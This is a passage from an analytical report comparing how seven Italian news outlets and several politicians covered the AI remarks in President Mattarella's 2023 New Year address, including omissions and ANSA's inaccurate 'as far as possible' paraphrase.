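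That is a change from New Year's Eve 2023, when he accused only people of wanting improper control. He may have meant the machines as a figure of speech for their owners, whom he criticised on the same occasion. On 26 October he again spoke about people, asking for quick action to prevent misuse and to keep AI from becoming a tool of domination by a few, according to Zazoom's *Mattarella* (2026). A month later, according to another Zazoom item titled *Mattarella* (2026), he said AI offered attractive prospects but also risked an "arretramento dell'uomo" (a retreat of the human being).

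## How Italian media and politicians responded

### The audience

Carugati reported in *il manifesto* that 10.6 million Italians, just under a fifth of the population, watched the message live. Carugati did not give a source, but the figure is within the usual range for these messages, near the low end. La Voce di New York's *Da Einaudi a Mattarella* (2023) puts their average audience at 10 to 15 million, using data going back to 1987 from Auditel, the company that measures Italian television audiences.

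The audience was about 7 per cent larger than for Mattarella's message of 31 December 2016, which 9,887,000 people watched on six channels. According to Blitz Quotidiano's *Auditel, Mattarella batte Papa e regina Elisabetta*, just over half of the 2016 viewers watched on Rai1, the main public channel, and a quarter on the commercial channel Canale 5. Together the six channels had about 58 per cent of everyone watching television at the time. Queen Elizabeth's Christmas speech drew 7.7 million viewers in Britain, which has a slightly larger population.

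People who watched the address in 2023 heard both passages on AI in full, but the second is only 21 words long and takes about ten seconds to say. Anyone who missed that passage, or the whole speech, depended on press coverage.

### Seven reports compared

ANSA published two reports on the speech in English. Its main report (ANSA, 2023) covered all the principal subjects, and a separate dispatch at 21:06 that evening, *AI a revolution, let it remain human* (2023), covered only the first AI passage. Italy News, an English-language site, published *President's End of Year Speech 2024* the next day and followed ANSA closely. *Il manifesto*, a left-wing daily, ran Carugati's report on 2 January, and La Voce di New York covered the speech for Italian readers abroad. The other two reports are *Mattarella vola alto* ("Mattarella flies high") from Blitz Quotidiano, a national news site, and *Il presidente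 di Camera di Commercio* (2024) from VareseNews, a local site in Lombardy.

| Report | Leads on | Where AI appears | What it quotes on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANSA, main report | Love and violence against women | In the opening summary, then after peace | Most of the first AI passage |
| ANSA, AI dispatch | AI | Throughout | The same lines |
| Italy News | Love and violence against women | Under its own subheading, after peace | The same lines |
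| Carugati | Peace | Late, after the examples of solidarity | The line on remaining human and its definition |
| La Voce di New York | Peace, and the constitutional reform he left out | Nowhere | Nothing |
| Blitz Quotidiano | Love | Under its own subheading, in the middle | Fragments of the first AI passage |
| VareseNews | The values behind the speech | In the second half, through a local reaction | Nothing from Mattarella directly |

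These six outlets do not include Italy's largest dailies, such as *Corriere della Sera*, *la Repubblica* and *La Stampa*. Nor do they include *Il Sole 24 Ore*, *Avvenire*, RaiNews or Sky TG24. Two of the six write in English and one is local, so their choices don't show how the Italian press as a whole covered the address.

### Promise or risk

ANSA and *il manifesto* quoted some of the same sentences but introduced them in opposite ways. ANSA's opening summary listed "the promise of AI, which must remain human" among Mattarella's topics. In *il manifesto*, Carugati listed the lines among the president's worries, alongside the disorder of a world whose old balance of power is ending, and wrote of "the risks arising from artificial intelligence". The published speech does not mention an old balance of power.

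The speech supports both descriptions, but each outlet left out the best evidence for its own. ANSA did not quote Mattarella's statement that the changes under way could have positive effects on people's lives. Carugati omitted his warning about improper control by those who manage AI, but quoted him on the duty to keep the revolution human, which implies some danger without specifying it.

Carugati took his stronger material on risk from Mattarella's letter to Pope Francis of 1 January, so his readers learned more about the president's view of AI than the television audience did. He wrote that Mattarella shared this concern about risk with the Pope, and he summarised the president's call for global governance and his fear of more destructive weapons. Mattarella had also mentioned the Pope on television, but not in connection with AI. Carugati said that the letter came on the Monday, so an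 attentive reader can distinguish it from the address.

ANSA's separate dispatch on AI probably reflects how a news agency works rather than a judgment that AI was one of the main themes of the evening. ANSA's main report reads like a series of short items joined together, on peace, AI, hospital waiting lists and tax evasion, and several have their own introductory sentence. ANSA may well have sent out the others separately too. Still, anyone who saw only the AI dispatch would not have known that Mattarella spent four times as long on war and peace.

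Blitz Quotidiano covered technology in two sentences under the subheading "Tecnologia e progresso inarrestabile" (technology and unstoppable progress). The second sentence joins pieces of two different sentences from the address into one quotation. Mattarella had said that his listeners were in the middle of a great historical leap at the start of the third millennium. Blitz Quotidiano left out the leap, so in its version he says only that Italians are at the beginning of the third millennium but must keep the revolution human. The same report garbles his line about getting used to civilian deaths, so haste is a more likely explanation for the omission than any opinion about AI.

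La Voce di New York summed up the speech as being about peace, war, responsibility and values for the young, and left out AI. Mattarella's text follows its first AI passage with the conclusion "Viviamo, quindi, un passaggio epocale" (we are therefore living through an epochal change). La Voce di New York kept this sentence but removed "quindi" (therefore) and moved the sentence after the lines on voting and democracy, so its readers did not learn that Mattarella had been talking about technology.

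### "As far as possible"

In both reports, ANSA introduced the first AI passage by writing that AI "should remain as far as possible human". Mattarella did not say "as far as possible". ANSA did not put its paraphrase in quotation marks, and a few lines later it correctly quoted him as saying that "we must ensure" the revolution remains human.

Mattarella could have added "as far as possible" on the night, but this is unlikely because ANSA's quotation of the line on AI does not contain the phrase. The agency's reporters seem to have worked from the speech as he gave it, since their quotations include the word "possession", which the Quirinale's text lacks.

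ANSA's addition of "as far as possible" weakens what Mattarella asked for. He stated a duty without making it depend on how difficult it might be. With the added words, a company or government could accept the duty and then claim that competition, cost or the technology itself had kept it from doing more. ANSA probably didn't intend this, because it wrote simply that AI "must remain human" in the summary at the top of its main report.

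ANSA also changed what Mattarella said must remain human. He was referring to the revolution, meaning the upheaval in how people work and live with one another, but ANSA's headline and the sentence introducing his quotation refer to AI instead. A reader could take that as a wish for machines that resemble people, which he never expressed. ANSA's direct quotation follows the Italian in applying the phrase to the revolution. Italy News repeated ANSA's introductory sentence almost word for word, including the qualification.

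### The sentence nobody quoted

None of the seven reports quoted or paraphrased the second AI passage, though three covered nearby parts of the speech. La Voce di New York quoted Mattarella on voting, polls and social media, up to his statement that democracy consists in the exercise of freedom. Only one sentence, about the duty of public officials, separates that statement from the AI passage. Italy News resumed its quotation with the sentence right after the passage, the one against resignation. Carugati combined the remark about polls and social media with the later description of participation as "a right to freedom", omitting everything in between.

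The wording may explain this better than any lack of interest. The passage is a fragment with no main verb, it depends on the word "freedom" from the sentences before it, and its key term, "gestori" (managers), needs explaining. By contrast, "We must ensure that the revolution remains human" is a complete thought that fits in a headline. The passage's position probably mattered too, because a reporter sorting the speech by subject would have taken AI from the first passage and could easily have treated another mention of it, in the part about voting, as an aside.

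These reports left out the second passage, the only one in which Mattarella accused anyone. Without it, his remarks on AI sound like general advice that doesn't identify anyone to worry about.

### The politicians

Giorgia Meloni telephoned Mattarella that evening. According to Palazzo Chigi (2023), the prime minister's office, she praised the depth and vision of the address, particularly on the path towards peace, and thanked him especially for his attention to young people and their expectations. The statement also records full agreement on employment and adequate wages, safety at work and an efficient public health service. It presents these as shared aims, though Mattarella had raised most of them as problems in Italy.

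Palazzo Chigi's statement on Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni's call to Mattarella did not mention AI. A courtesy call about a speech on peace and hardship may not have seemed the occasion to raise it. Indifference is a less likely reason, since AI was already on the government's agenda for the G7. Her ministers were no more specific. La Voce di New York quoted the interior minister, Matteo Piantedosi, on the "precious" points for reflection the president had offered for the challenges ahead, and reported that the minister for institutional reforms, Elisabetta Casellati, reacted in much the same way as Meloni. It attributed the governing majority's praise partly to relief that Mattarella had not brought up the constitutional reform.

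The opposition also praised the speech, and Carugati quoted three responses from the left and the unions:

- Elly Schlein, leader of the Democratic Party, said Mattarella had reaffirmed the constitutional values of peace and social justice.
- Giuseppe Conte, a former prime minister who led the Five Star Movement, heard "an unequivocal push to change things" and not to accept war and underpaid labour.
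- Maurizio Landini, head of the trade union confederation CGIL, called the president a "builder of peace" and asked for the full implementation of the Constitution.

Landini's silence on AI is the most noticeable of the three, because automation is an obvious subject for a union leader. But Mattarella did not mention the automation of jobs in the televised message, so Landini had little to respond to.

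According to Carugati, who plainly disapproved, Matteo Salvini, the leader of the League and a deputy prime minister, used the speech to present himself as the victim of a climate of hatred and falsehood. Mattarella had condemned online hatred and unfounded accusations against opponents, so Salvini could apply parts of the speech to himself. Blitz Quotidiano listed Salvini among those who approved of the message, along with the former prime minister Matteo Renzi, Tajani and the left-wing leader Nicola Fratoianni, but did not report what any of them said.

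None of the politicians quoted in these reports commented on AI. The evidence for this is fairly good in Meloni's case, because the government published its own account of the call. Journalists quoted only a sentence or two from the others, whose longer statements may have mentioned technology. Each politician picked out a theme they already campaigned on, and the AI lines were of little use for that. Mattarella had proposed no law and criticised no company by name, and no party was likely to oppose his call for the revolution to remain human.

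### A reply from Varese

The only person quoted on AI was Mauro Vitiello, president of the Chamber of Commerce in Varese, an industrial province north-west of Milan. He told VareseNews that AI was the technology behind the move from "industry 4.0" (networked and automated factories) to "5.0", which the European Commission uses to mean industry that also puts workers and sustainability at its centre. In this new phase, he said, the crucial element could only be "la persona con la sua dignità e le sue capacità" (the person, with their dignity and abilities).

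Mattarella's central idea was that technical change must respect dignity. Vitiello kept this idea, added abilities to dignity, and presented it as a challenge that local businesses wanted to win so that Varese would remain prosperous and attractive to young people. Protecting dignity and staying prosperous can go together, for instance when a firm trains its workers to use AI instead of replacing them. But they can also conflict, and Vitiello did not say which should take priority when the most profitable use of AI is bad for the people who work with it.

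He also cited the speech in support of his chamber's new multi-year plan, crediting Mattarella with ideas on ecological and energy sustainability. Mattarella had mentioned a worsening environmental crisis in a single clause and had not discussed energy.

None of the seven reports includes a technology expert or a critic of Mattarella's remarks on AI. Nobody in them asked him what he meant by AI that "feeds itself" or which managers of AI he had in mind.
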